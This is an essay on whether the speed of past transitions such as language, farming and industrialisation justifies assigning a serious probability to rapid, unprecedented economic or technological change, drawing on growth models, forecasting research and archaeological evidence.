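# Whether past upheavals and transitions justify giving real probability to rapid, unprecedented change

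## What is being asked, and what counts as rapid, unprecedented change?

Forecasters who look many decades or centuries ahead disagree in large part about what to infer from a small set of past events. The appearance of life, the evolution of humans with language, the start of farming and the rise of industry each changed the pace and limits of what came later. Some forecasters infer that another change of that size could come, perhaps within a lifetime, and that it deserves a serious probability. Others think these events are too few and too peculiar to support that inference.

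If someone in 1700 had projected the size of the world economy by extending the trend of the previous thousand years, they would have missed the largest economic change in thousands of years. World output then took hundreds of years to double. Even at a generous rate of one doubling every 300 years, they would have predicted that the economy would only double by 2000. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) gives a growth factor of 37 for the twentieth century alone. Yet the same forecasting method had worked well enough in almost every earlier century.

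People who predict a transformed world are usually wrong. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) describes how, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population has since fallen below that curve. Roodman puts its growth in 2020 at about 1% a year, and the United Nations expected growth to slow further by 2100. So forecasters who always expect continuity will be right in most centuries but wrong in the ones that matter most, and those who always expect upheaval will raise many false alarms.

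### Records and transitions

An extremal event is an unusually large outcome of a process that itself stays the same. For example, a river that floods every spring will eventually flood higher than anyone has seen, because the same valley and pattern of rainfall produce small floods in most years and an enormous one occasionally.

The start of farming was a transitional event, meaning that it changed the process itself, and the old rates and limits no longer held. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, and the farming population about every 900 years. A run of good hunting seasons could not produce such a change. Famous inventions are not necessarily transitional either. Hanson puts fire, writing, computers and plastics among the innovations that happened within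 an era without changing its basic growth rate.

This working distinction depends on how one describes the process. When Roodman plots world output on logarithmic scales against the years remaining until 2050, the farming and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a nearly straight line. Anyone who accepts that line as the right description will say that a single process ran throughout. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of event call for different evidence. We can learn something about large floods from a long record of small ones, but very little about how fast farmers will multiply from a long record of foraging bands.

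### The usual list

Hanson's 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* lists "perhaps four" transitions: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In *A Single Historical Continuum* (2011), the historian David Christian emphasizes symbolic language, because it lets people pass on what they learn in enough detail for knowledge to accumulate over generations. Other writers start with the origin of life.

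| Transition | Approximate date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Life | By about 3.5 billion years ago, on a planet 4.5 billion years old | Adaptation by natural selection |
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago (Hanson) | Learning within one lifetime |
| Humans | 2 million years ago for the earliest (Hanson); 200,000 for modern humans (Christian) | Migration into many new environments |
| Symbolic language | No agreed date; scattered signs of creativity from perhaps 250,000 years ago, plain ones from 50,000 (Christian) | Knowledge that accumulates across generations |
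| Farming | From 10,000 years ago | Dense settlement; output doubling about every 900 years (Hanson) |
| Industry | Roughly the last 200 to 300 years | Output doubling about every 15 years (Hanson) |

The number of past growth transitions is unsettled. Roodman says economic growth accelerated markedly "at least twice" in the last 10,000 years. Hanson concedes that the transitions before farming are more speculative, and raises the possibility of an earlier era in which the universe was what grew.

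Nobody in 1700 could have drawn up this table. As Christian explains, scholars then could date events reliably only from written documents, which reach back about 5,000 years, and Christian tradition put the creation of the Earth about 6,000 years ago. Scholars could reliably date earlier events only from the middle of the twentieth century, using physical methods. Clair Patterson accurately dated the formation of the Earth in 1953. Forecasters today therefore have five or six dated transitions to learn from, compared with none in 1700.

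### How to measure growth

Most of the argument about the recent transitions uses gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. It equals the world's population multiplied by average income. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation Roodman did this work for, put it at $74 trillion for 2019, twice the figure for 2000.

The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. For a quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year it is about 23 years, and at 30% about 2.6 years. A doubling time of 900 years corresponds to growth of less than 0.08% a year, too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

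In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme form, in which the doublings shorten so quickly that the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time. In the middle column, the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and the fourth takes a quarter as long. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

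| Size reached | Exponential | Super-exponential, not hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 100 | year 100 | year 100 |
| 4 | year 200 | year 150 | year 150 |
| 8 | year 300 | year 183 | year 175 |
| 16 | year 400 | year 208 | year 187.5 |
| 1,024 | year 1,000 | year 293 | year 199.8 |
| Infinity | never | never | year 200 |

Someone who saw only the first 150 years could not tell the last two columns apart.

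Roodman writes the general rule as d*y*/d*t* = *sy*^(1+*B*), where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. The growth rate is *sy*^*B*, so *B* measures how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is exponential when *B* is zero and hyperbolic when *B* is above zero. The last column of the table shows the case *B* = 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted a curve from this hyperbolic family to population. No real economy or population reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic curve that fits the past must stop fitting before the date when it becomes infinite. That may happen early, while the world still looks familiar, or only after enormous further growth.

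### Four different claims

"Rapid, unprecedented change" can mean at least four things, and a single piece of history may support one of them while counting against another.

One kind of rapid, unprecedented change is a faster era of world growth, in which gross world product settles into a new, shorter doubling time. An economy that went from doubling every 20 years to doubling every 10, or growing about 7% a year, would qualify. Hanson expects the next era to have a doubling time of a month or less, but the definition doesn't require growth that fast.

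Explosive growth is defined by speed alone. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, sets the threshold at 30% a year, ten times the average since 1900. Britain and the United States took about 70 years to electrify factories and homes; Davidson estimates that at ten times the pace, this would have taken seven. The world could cross the threshold by entering a new era or by speeding up smoothly without one.

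A technological discontinuity is a narrower kind of change. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, measures it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate were skipped. Suppose a machine's performance was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new design reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. By this measure, nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. Neither nuclear weapons nor any other invention of the period had much visible effect on total output. Hanson reports that world growth was relatively steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no short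 acceleration in it traces back to a particular technology. Hanson attributes this to diminishing returns, since an economy has many parts and even a very large improvement in one usually does little for the whole.

The most alarming of the four is a decisive lead, in which one firm, state or machine pulls so far ahead that nobody else can check it. AI Impacts' page on discontinuities in AI lists this as something a jump in technology "lends itself to", so it is a possible consequence that needs its own argument. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argues against a decisive lead from the same transitions that supposedly point to a much faster era. Early adopters gained in each transition, but by less each time. Hanson offers three reasons. Fewer generations now fit into each doubling time, so pioneers have less time to outbreed everyone else. Ideas spread more easily by copying, without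 their holders having to displace other people. And economies depend on one another over larger areas, so Britain, which began the industrial revolution, gained little on the rest of Western Europe.

That last example is less reassuring than Hanson suggests, because Western Europe as a whole gained a great deal on the rest of the world. A reader of the post added that people could copy farms and steam engines once they had seen them, whereas the owner of an AI system can keep its code on a private server. One can accept the historical case for a faster era and remain undecided about whether anyone would gain a decisive lead.

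### Inside and outside views

The standard vocabulary for using the past in this way comes from research on why plans overrun. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after years of missing their own deadlines. They called this the planning fallacy and traced it to the habit of thinking through the parts of the job at hand. A building goes up on time only if the deliveries arrive, the workers do not strike and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but if ten things can independently go wrong, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky advised planners to ask instead how long such projects usually take.

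Forecasters can reason from the causes and details of the case at hand, which is called the inside view, or from the record of similar cases, which is called the outside view. To take the outside view, they choose a reference class, the set of past cases with which they group the new one, and calculate a base rate, which is how often the event happened among the cases where it could have happened. If the class is the last hundred centuries, two of them, by the usual account, saw the start of a faster growth era, which gives a base rate of 2% per century. If the class instead goes back two million years, to the earliest humans, the same two transitions give a base rate of 0.01% per century. Both figures are calculated correctly, but forecasters disagree about which class is the right one.

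Kahneman and Tversky kept a role for the inside view. In their worked example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The expert thinks that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. They turn this into a score of predictive accuracy, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move the forecast that fraction of the way from the average to the expert's guess, to 8,800. If the expert had no predictive skill, the forecast would be 4,000. A publisher can check such skill against past sales, but nobody has a comparable record for forecasts about whole centuries. Kahneman and Tversky say that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on outcomes.

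They also recognized the most important objection here, that a forecaster who stays close to the average of past cases will hardly ever predict an unprecedented outcome. They answered that a fallible predictor can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others, and that in most situations the harm from these errors outweighs the benefit. Staying close to the average is good advice for a publisher who must name a single sales figure, but it is less helpful to someone who can state a probability, since giving an exceptional outcome a 5% chance is not a prediction that it will happen.

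The inside and outside views give different forecasts for the world economy. Roodman sets out a reasonable inside view in which world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing, income per person in the United States has risen by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and poorer countries will grow more slowly as they catch up. Over twelve thousand years, however, the growth rate has risen, so an outside view based on that record allows for much faster growth. Roodman thinks the outside view should temper the inside view somewhat rather than replace it.

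### What makes a probability "real"

In this dispute, a real probability is one large enough to change what a sensible person or government would do, such as 1% or 10% a century. The mere fact that a change is logically possible is almost no reason to expect it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $200 million loss if the change came. If the chance of the change is 1%, the precaution saves $2 million on average and is worth taking. If the chance is one in a million, it saves only $200 on average and is not. A yearly probability can look negligible even when the probability over a century is not, since a steady 10% chance per century is only about 0.1% a year.

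In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth driven by AI before 2100 at 10% or more. Davidson got this figure by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows. Davidson also put at least 25% on a marked slowdown, with the world economy doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100. Davidson argues, among other things, that growth has already sped up so much that it would be strange to rule out its happening again. That argument alone shows only that the probability is above zero, and most of the dispute is about whether it is as high as 10%.

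Confidently denying that rapid, unprecedented change will happen also requires evidence. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky review, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but it typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Many of these were almanac questions, and weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, showed no such overconfidence. Nobody gets that kind of practice at forecasting centuries. Kahneman and Tversky also found that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and admit when pressed that under other conditions "all bets are off". A forecast of 2.5% growth may therefore be excellent for a future without a transition, but include no estimate of how likely a transition is.

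## How sudden were language, farming and industry?

Specialists disagree about how quickly language, farming and industry each developed, and the answer affects what forecasters should look for today. The years just before a sudden transition look ordinary, so a calm present would be little evidence against another one starting soon. But if transitions build up over many generations, early signs should be visible, and their absence counts against an imminent change.

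### Language and modern behaviour

Speech leaves no remains, so archaeologists date language indirectly, from objects that seem to need shared symbols, such as beads, pigments and engraved patterns. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the orthodox view for a long time was that modern behaviours appeared together in Europe about 50,000 years ago.

Richard Klein also thinks the change was late and sudden, but places it in Africa. According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, he dates it to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago and attributes it to genetic mutations affecting the brain. In their 2000 paper "The revolution that wasn't", Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea of a revolution and argued that people in Africa developed modern behaviour piece by piece, beginning 200,000 to 150,000 years ago.

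Migration may explain why the European record looked so abrupt. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* dates the expansion of modern humans out of Africa to about 70,000 years ago and the extinction of their last rivals to about 40,000 years ago. When newcomers bring a finished culture, the record changes abruptly at every site they settle, even if their ancestors took 100,000 years to develop that culture.

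African finds have since made Klein's date look too late. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people engraved ochre and made shell beads between about 78,000 and 71,000 years ago. *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5 (c. 105–90 Ka) Lithic Industries* examines deeper layers at the cave, which suggest that some of these innovations grew out of older techniques.

Genetic evidence suggests that the capacity for language is older still. Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, note that every living human population has full language. If the capacity had evolved after populations began to separate, some of them should lack it or have something quite different. The earliest known split divided the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else, so the capacity should be at least as old as that split. They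 collected 15 genetic estimates of when the split happened. The median was 136,000 years ago for studies of the whole genome, 138,000 for the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, and 110,000 for mitochondrial DNA, which passes through mothers. They put the split at 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

This is only the latest date by which the capacity existed. It doesn't show when people began to talk or whether the capacity evolved in one step or many, as Miyagawa and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument also assumes that a capacity arising later could not have spread between populations through interbreeding. If the argument holds, it rules out a language mutation 50,000 years ago. Miyagawa and colleagues propose that language triggered symbolic behaviour, which they say became routine only around 100,000 years ago. That is 35,000 years after the genetic date, or between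 15,000 and 55,000 given the error in that date.

The slow pace of earlier innovation can still support the case for a sharp break. According to *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, a standstill of hundreds of thousands of years, sometimes more than a million, followed each technological advance until about 100,000 years ago, when innovations began to accumulate.

In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African record region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different periods, with long stretches in which nothing accumulated. They found no threshold at which a complete package of modern behaviour appears, and no steady build-up across the continent. Old techniques also survived alongside new ones. *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene*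 cites a site in Ethiopia where people kept to an older tool tradition some 60,000 years after others in eastern Africa had abandoned it. Scerri and Will attribute much of this pattern to small, poorly connected populations, which took many millennia to reach the critical mass at which each generation could reliably build on the last.

The evidence therefore counts against both a single mutation 50,000 years ago and a steady climb that began 200,000 years ago. Change could still have been rapid once a critical mass of people were connected. Nobody has established when or where that happened, and if Scerri and Will are right, it may have happened several times.

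### Farming

Ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when ripe and scatter their seed, while domesticated ears stay whole until someone threshes them. The break leaves a smooth scar on a wild ear and a rough one on a domesticated ear, so archaeologists can count ancient fragments of each kind to track domestication over time.

Researchers once expected crop domestication to be quick. Hillman and Davies, who experimented with an early wheat called einkorn, concluded that people could have domesticated it within 20 to 200 years. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, archaeologists also thought the first finds from the Fertile Crescent showed a rapid transition, until richer finds suggested that people had cultivated the plants for thousands of years before they were fully domesticated. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* estimates that domestication took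 3,000 to 4,000 years for wheat and barley, starting in the tenth millennium BC, and that it also took millennia for Chinese rice.

The traits changed at different times. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, report that larger grains appear at many sites in southwest Asia between 9700 and 8700 BC, but ears that hold their grain became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BC. They compared two settlements at el-Hemmeh in Jordan. The ears were wild in the earlier settlement, of about 9400 to 8700 BC, and domesticated in the later one, of about 7500 to 7000 BC, but the barley grains were almost the same size in both, averaging 2.40 mm and then 2.47 mm in breadth. Carbon isotopes in the grains, which record how much water the plants had, showed that larger grains tended to grow in wetter conditions.

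Some of the early increase in grain size may therefore have come from good watering rather than genetic change. If so, genetic domestication began later than the large grains suggest, and took less time. The finds from El-Hemmeh cannot show how fast the ears changed, because at least 1,200 years separate the two settlements.

Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, object to using counts of rough scars to measure the pace of domestication. If a wheat plant has only one of the two mutations needed for a fully domesticated ear, its ear shatters at the top and holds at the bottom. One plant can then leave both wild-looking and domesticated-looking fragments, in proportions that depend partly on whether people harvested before or after the top fell off. A slow rise in rough scars may reflect changing harvests as well as changing genes. Peleg and colleagues contrast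 the slow model with one in which knowledgeable people domesticated the crops quickly, in one area, on purpose. Their objection weakens the evidence for slow change in wheat but does not show that the change was fast. It is weaker for barley, in which the loss of either of two genes stops the ear from shattering, and it does not explain the slow change in Chinese rice.

The way people lived could have changed more sharply even though plants changed slowly. Lenton and Scheffer (2023), in *Spread of the cycles*, describe two thresholds. The first came when crowding made wild food harder to get. Early farming often gave less food for the effort than foraging, so people took it up only then, and they could still go back. The second came when farming, which supports more people on the same land, had let the population grow beyond what foraging could feed. Giving up farming then meant starvation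 for many, so the change became hard to reverse.

Estimates of how long the whole transition took depend on which milestones are included. *Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* (LePoire, 2019) fitted an S-shaped curve to milestones from the first settled hunters, about 15,000 years ago, to metal tools, about 5,000 years ago. On this curve, the middle 80% of the transition took about 9,000 years. LePoire gives every milestone equal weight, so leaving out settled hunters or metal tools would shorten the estimate.

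### What several origins of farming say about repeatability

Lenton and Scheffer estimate that farming began independently 6 to 10 or more times, all in the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. People in the Americas and in China started farming without learning it from southwest Asia, so farming didn't depend on a single inventor, culture or plant.

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the Holocene covers less than 4% of that time. If farming had been equally likely to start at any time, the chance that six independent origins would all fall in the Holocene would be 0.04 to the sixth power, or about 4 in a billion. Larger recent populations gave farming more chances to start, but the timing still looks like the result of a shared change in conditions rather than six coincidences.

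Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age was too dry, too low in carbon dioxide and too unstable for people to live off crops. In their account, a milder, steadier climate then made farming possible, and competition between groups made it hard to avoid in the long run, since farmers could outnumber foragers.

Several facts fit this account. Peleg and colleagues note that people at Ohalo II, a site in the Levant, were gathering wheat, barley and oats in quantity 23,000 years ago. That was more than 10,000 years before anyone farmed. *Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat Supports a Dynamic Model* places the move to settled life in southwest Asia shortly after the last cold, dry spell, which ended about 11,600 years ago, though it also lists rival explanations, including labour productivity and a new worldview. Crowding alone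 could have pushed people into farming, but it would be odd for separate continents to become crowded enough within the same few thousand years.

Forecasters can infer from farming's several origins that a transition may be highly repeatable once the conditions are right, even if it had never happened before. But those origins all followed the same change of climate, so they are closer to one case than to six as evidence of how often such conditions arise. Farming was also not inevitable everywhere. LePoire points to peoples of northwestern North America who lived in permanent villages on abundant salmon and never took up farming.

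Unlike farming, industry did not arise independently in several places, but this is weak evidence that it was a fluke. Farming spread slowly enough for other regions to invent it for themselves. Steam engines and factories spread around the world within about two centuries, which left little time for a second invention. Parts of the industrial economy had appeared earlier: LePoire mentions blast furnaces in Han China, coke in Song China and a steam device in the first century.

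### Industry

The traditional account dates the start of modern economic growth to the industrial revolution, around 1800. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of how fast British output had grown during the industrial revolution. As Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) explain in *When Did Growth Begin?*, this implies that the British were already richer in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought, so some of their growth must have happened earlier.

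Bouscasse and colleagues set out to find when productivity, the output that people get from given amounts of land, labour and equipment, began to rise in England. They needed a way around the plague. After the Black Death of 1348, each surviving worker had more land to work, so wages rose without any improvement in technique. The simplest version of their model is

*W* = (1 − *α*) *A* (*Z*/*L*)^*α*

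where *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the fixed amount of land and *L* is the number of workers. From wages and population just before and after the Black Death they estimate *α* at 0.70. Halving the number of workers would then raise wages by about 62% (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62) with productivity unchanged. They count as productivity growth only the part of a wage change that population cannot explain.

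Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. By 1630, both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. Then wages and population began to rise together, which is possible under the formula only if productivity, *A*, is growing.

Their preferred estimates are zero growth in productivity before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. At 2% a decade productivity doubles in 350 years, and at 5% in about 140. The dates of this apparently slow build-up are uncertain. Although 1600 is the most likely single decade for the start, the simple model gives only a 60% chance that growth began before 1640. The model also assumes that growth sped up in 1810, so the estimates cannot show whether it rose then, a few decades earlier or gradually.

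The size of the speed-up also depends on the model. The simple version puts productivity growth at 4% a decade before 1810 and 19% after it, a nearly fivefold increase. The preferred version allows for investment in equipment and for the declining importance of land. Before steam power, most energy came from animals, people and firewood, which needed land for fodder, food and forest. The preferred model estimates that an extra 1% of land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760, but only 0.29% by 1860. Much of what counts as productivity growth in the simple model counts as an escape from dependence on land in the preferred one. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that this classification depends on how detailed the model is, so their low figure of 5% doesn't rule out a sharp change.

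The case for a sharp break is clearest in energy use. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce these figures for England and Wales from the historian E. A. Wrigley, in petajoules a year.

| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Everything else | 58 | 85 | 90 | 108 | 146 |

The doubling time for total energy use fell from about 110 years at the 1700–1750 growth rate to 27 years at the 1800–1850 rate. But this acceleration followed a long build-up. Coal use grew twelvefold between 1560 and 1700, by which time coal already supplied half of all energy used.

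A modest change in productivity growth could have large effects once the economy depended less on land. In the model, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages about fourfold in an economy as dependent on land as pre-industrial England, because a growing population would use up the rest of the gain. At England's 1860 level of dependence, the same growth would raise wages nineteenfold. The old limit had gone, so the industrial revolution was a transition in the sense used earlier, even if productivity rose gradually.

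People living in 1700 could hardly have known this. Earlier societies, including ancient Rome, Song China and the Islamic world, had also prospered for long periods before their growth faded, and England's century of slow growth looked much like the start of another such period. The historian Jack Goldstone calls these periods efflorescences, and the model of Bouscasse and colleagues allows them to last several hundred years.

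Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) defends a middle position, in which industrialisation was a single phase change spread over a few centuries. Farming economies got their energy from plants and animals, had few educated people and did almost no organised research, and all of this changed in roughly the same period. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, objected that a long list of causes makes a sharp break less likely, since each would normally change at a different time and overall growth would speed up smoothly. Garfinkel answered that the causes may have set one another off. In Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Such a chain explains why several changes came close together, but each step takes time, so it fits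 a transition of centuries better than one of decades.

### Sudden by which yardstick?

Much of the disagreement about suddenness comes from measuring against different things. The table compares one plausible length for each transition with a 70-year human life, the era before it, and the previous doubling time of population or output. For language, the length is the gap between the latest date for the capacity for language and the start of routine symbolic behaviour. For farming, it is the middle of the range for wheat and barley. For industry, it is the period from 1600 to 1860. The doubling times are Hanson's: 250,000 years for foragers and 900 for farmers.

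| Transition | Length in years | Human lifetimes | Share of the era before | Earlier doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 35,000 | 500 | 2% | 0.14 |
| Farming | 3,500 | 50 | 4% | 0.014 |
| Industry | 260 | 4 | 2% | 0.3 |

The eras before the three transitions lasted roughly 2 million years (from the earliest humans to routine symbolic behaviour), 90,000 years (from then to farming) and 11,000 years (from farming to 1600).

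Industry was by far the fastest of the three transitions when measured in lifetimes, though nobody lived through all of it. Measured in earlier doubling times, industry was the slowest and farming the fastest, about twenty times faster than industry. Measured as a share of the preceding era, all three were similarly brief. Farming can therefore be correctly described as taking millennia or as sudden, depending on the measure.

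Some of these results change with the assumed length of the transition. Klein's 10,000 years for modern behaviour is 0.04 of a doubling time, while the roughly 150,000 years implied by McBrearty and Brooks's account is 0.6. LePoire's 9,000 years for farming raises its figure to 0.04, still well below industry's. The ancient doubling times are rough because they rest on poor population estimates, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for farming's figure to exceed industry's.

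Forecasts based on this history depend heavily on how the length of a transition is measured. If the next transition took between 0.014 and 0.3 of the 23-year doubling time at 3% annual growth, it would last between four months and seven years. If it took at least four lifetimes, it would last centuries. We cannot tell from the record which measure will apply, because something different limited the pace each time. Cereal domestication could advance only one harvest at a time, however slowly the human population was growing. English industry could grow only as fast as people sank mines, built machines and learned new trades. To choose between months and centuries, a forecaster needs some idea of what the slowest step would be next time.

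### How a world total can jump

How sudden a transition looks depends as much on where growth is measured as on which measure is used. In the exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano points out that a world total can seem to jump when a small group grows much faster than everyone else, because the group is already growing fast by the time it is large enough to affect the total.

Suppose the world produces 1,000 units a year. A large region produces 990 of them and grows by 0.1% a year, while a small region produces 10 and grows by 3% a year. Neither growth rate ever changes.

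| Year | Slow region | Fast region | World | Fast region's share | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.13% |
| 50 | 1,041 | 44 | 1,085 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1,094 | 192 | 1,286 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 1,150 | 843 | 1,993 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 1,209 | 3,694 | 4,903 | 75% | 2.3% |
| 250 | 1,271 | 16,192 | 17,463 | 93% | 2.8% |

World output rises by only 29% in the first hundred years and almost quadruples in the next hundred. World growth ends up more than twenty times faster than it began, although growth never speeds up within either region. A historian who saw only the world column would place a revolution around year 150. But the small region began to grow at 3% before the table starts, and that is the event that needs explaining.

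A bend in world output is therefore poor evidence about how suddenly a transition began. The world total would later look much the same whether the small region had reached 3% overnight or over two centuries. Evidence from where the change started is more useful, and for industry the English estimates suggest a start spread over generations. Christiano finds the case for a sharp change most convincing for farming. People both found and produced food, and the amount they found hardly grew while the amount they produced did. Growth in total food could therefore pick up quickly once produced food made up a large part of it.

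The same arithmetic limits how much warning world figures can give. Christiano applies it to AI by imagining an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. At 1% of the economy, that part would add only about half a percentage point to yearly growth, less than the usual difference between a good year and a bad one. At 10%, it would add about 5 points, and a year or two later about 10.

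## Are the historical examples chosen because they look sudden?

Every event on the usual list of great transitions is there because someone thought it mattered. The list is therefore a poor guide to how often such events happen, just as interviews with lottery winners are to the odds of winning. If forecasters pick dramatic cases and leave out uneventful centuries and inventions that changed little, sudden change will look more common than it is.

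Hindsight may also distort the timing of events. Several writers have noticed that great events seem to come closer and closer together towards the present, and some have extrapolated the pattern to a date within a few decades.

### Milestones that converge on the present

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil charted major events from the formation of our galaxy to modern times. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. On logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten, the points lie close to a straight line.

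One version of the chart used 27 "canonical milestones" that the forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled in Geneva. At almost the same time, the physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" in Moscow. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to each list. He first turned the waits into rates, so that a wait of 100 years became a rate of one event per century. For Modis's list, the best fit was

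rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

where *t* is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. It gives about one great event per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. Panov's list produced almost the same formula, with 1.9 on top and the year 2027 below. Both curves accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the rate.

The formula sets the rate at 2 divided by the time left until 2029, so the wait for the next event is half of that time, and each milestone is roughly half as old as the one before. Modis's later entries follow this pattern: farming 11,000 years ago, writing and the wheel 4,907, Greek democracy and the Buddha 2,437, the fall of Rome 1,440, the Renaissance 539, the industrial revolution 225, modern physics 100, and the structure of DNA 50.

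### How memory can produce acceleration

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Schmidhuber found the same pattern in his own list of events, then gave a reason to distrust it. The list starts about 41,000 years before 2040, when modern humans were spreading from Africa, and each later entry halves the time remaining until 2040. But he suggests that people and their history books may give equal space to periods that double in length the further back they go, so that the events of two to four lifetimes ago get as much space as those of four to eight lifetimes ago. Important events would then seem to speed up towards the present, no matter when the historian lived.

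Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. Western printing had arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge around 1540.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a village has had one fire every year for a thousand years, and its chronicler remembers only one fire from each of six periods: 1 to 3 years ago, 3 to 10, 10 to 30, 30 to 100, 100 to 300, and 300 to 1,000.

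| Remembered fire (years ago) | Wait until the next remembered fire (years) | Wait as a share of the fire's age |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 570 | 81% |
| 130 | 50 | 38% |
| 80 | 65 | 81% |
| 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 2 | none yet | |

In the chronicle, fires become more than a hundred times as frequent, going from one every 570 years to one every 5, although their real frequency in the village never changed. A straight line on logarithmic scales accounts for 97% of the variation in the recorded rate. On that line, the rate is inversely proportional to the fire's age raised to the power 1.02. Korotayev's fits to the two milestone lists gave powers of 1.003 and 1.01.

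Plots of the wait until the next event against each event's age tend to look straight for two reasons. The wait cannot exceed the event's age, because the next event must lie in the past. People who compile short lists also seldom include two events very close together, so the wait is rarely a tiny fraction of the age. In Modis's list, every wait is between 34% and 90% of the event's age. That spread is less than threefold, which is barely visible on a logarithmic chart that runs from 50 years to 10 billion. Even dates scattered at random along that scale would typically give a fit of about 97%.

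The straight line therefore shows that the listed events are closer together in recent times than in the distant past, but not whether this is because history sped up or because people remember recent events in more detail.

### Do independent lists agree?

Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their events, but the agreement between their lists persuaded him. The two men didn't know of each other's work, shared no sources, and hadn't tried to fit this formula. Von Foerster's population curve also gave nearly the same date, with an exponent of 0.99.

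But any list spread fairly evenly along a logarithmic scale will give a power near 1 and a date near the present, as the village fires do. A better test is whether the two authors picked the same events. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Both include the extinction of the dinosaurs, early hominids and the first stone tools, but only Modis has the first flowering plants and the first orang-utan. Korotayev calls the match over this stretch weak and takes this as a sign that the lists are independent. But the weak match also undermines his case, because if the world had jumped at particular moments, independent observers should have found the same jumps.

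The dates seem to match better than the names, but hardly better than random dates would. Each of Panov's seven dates is within 25% of one of Modis's, and on average they differ from the nearest one by a factor of about 1.2. Modis's dates are so closely packed that a date placed at random on a logarithmic scale over this stretch would differ from the nearest one by a factor of about 1.25 on average.

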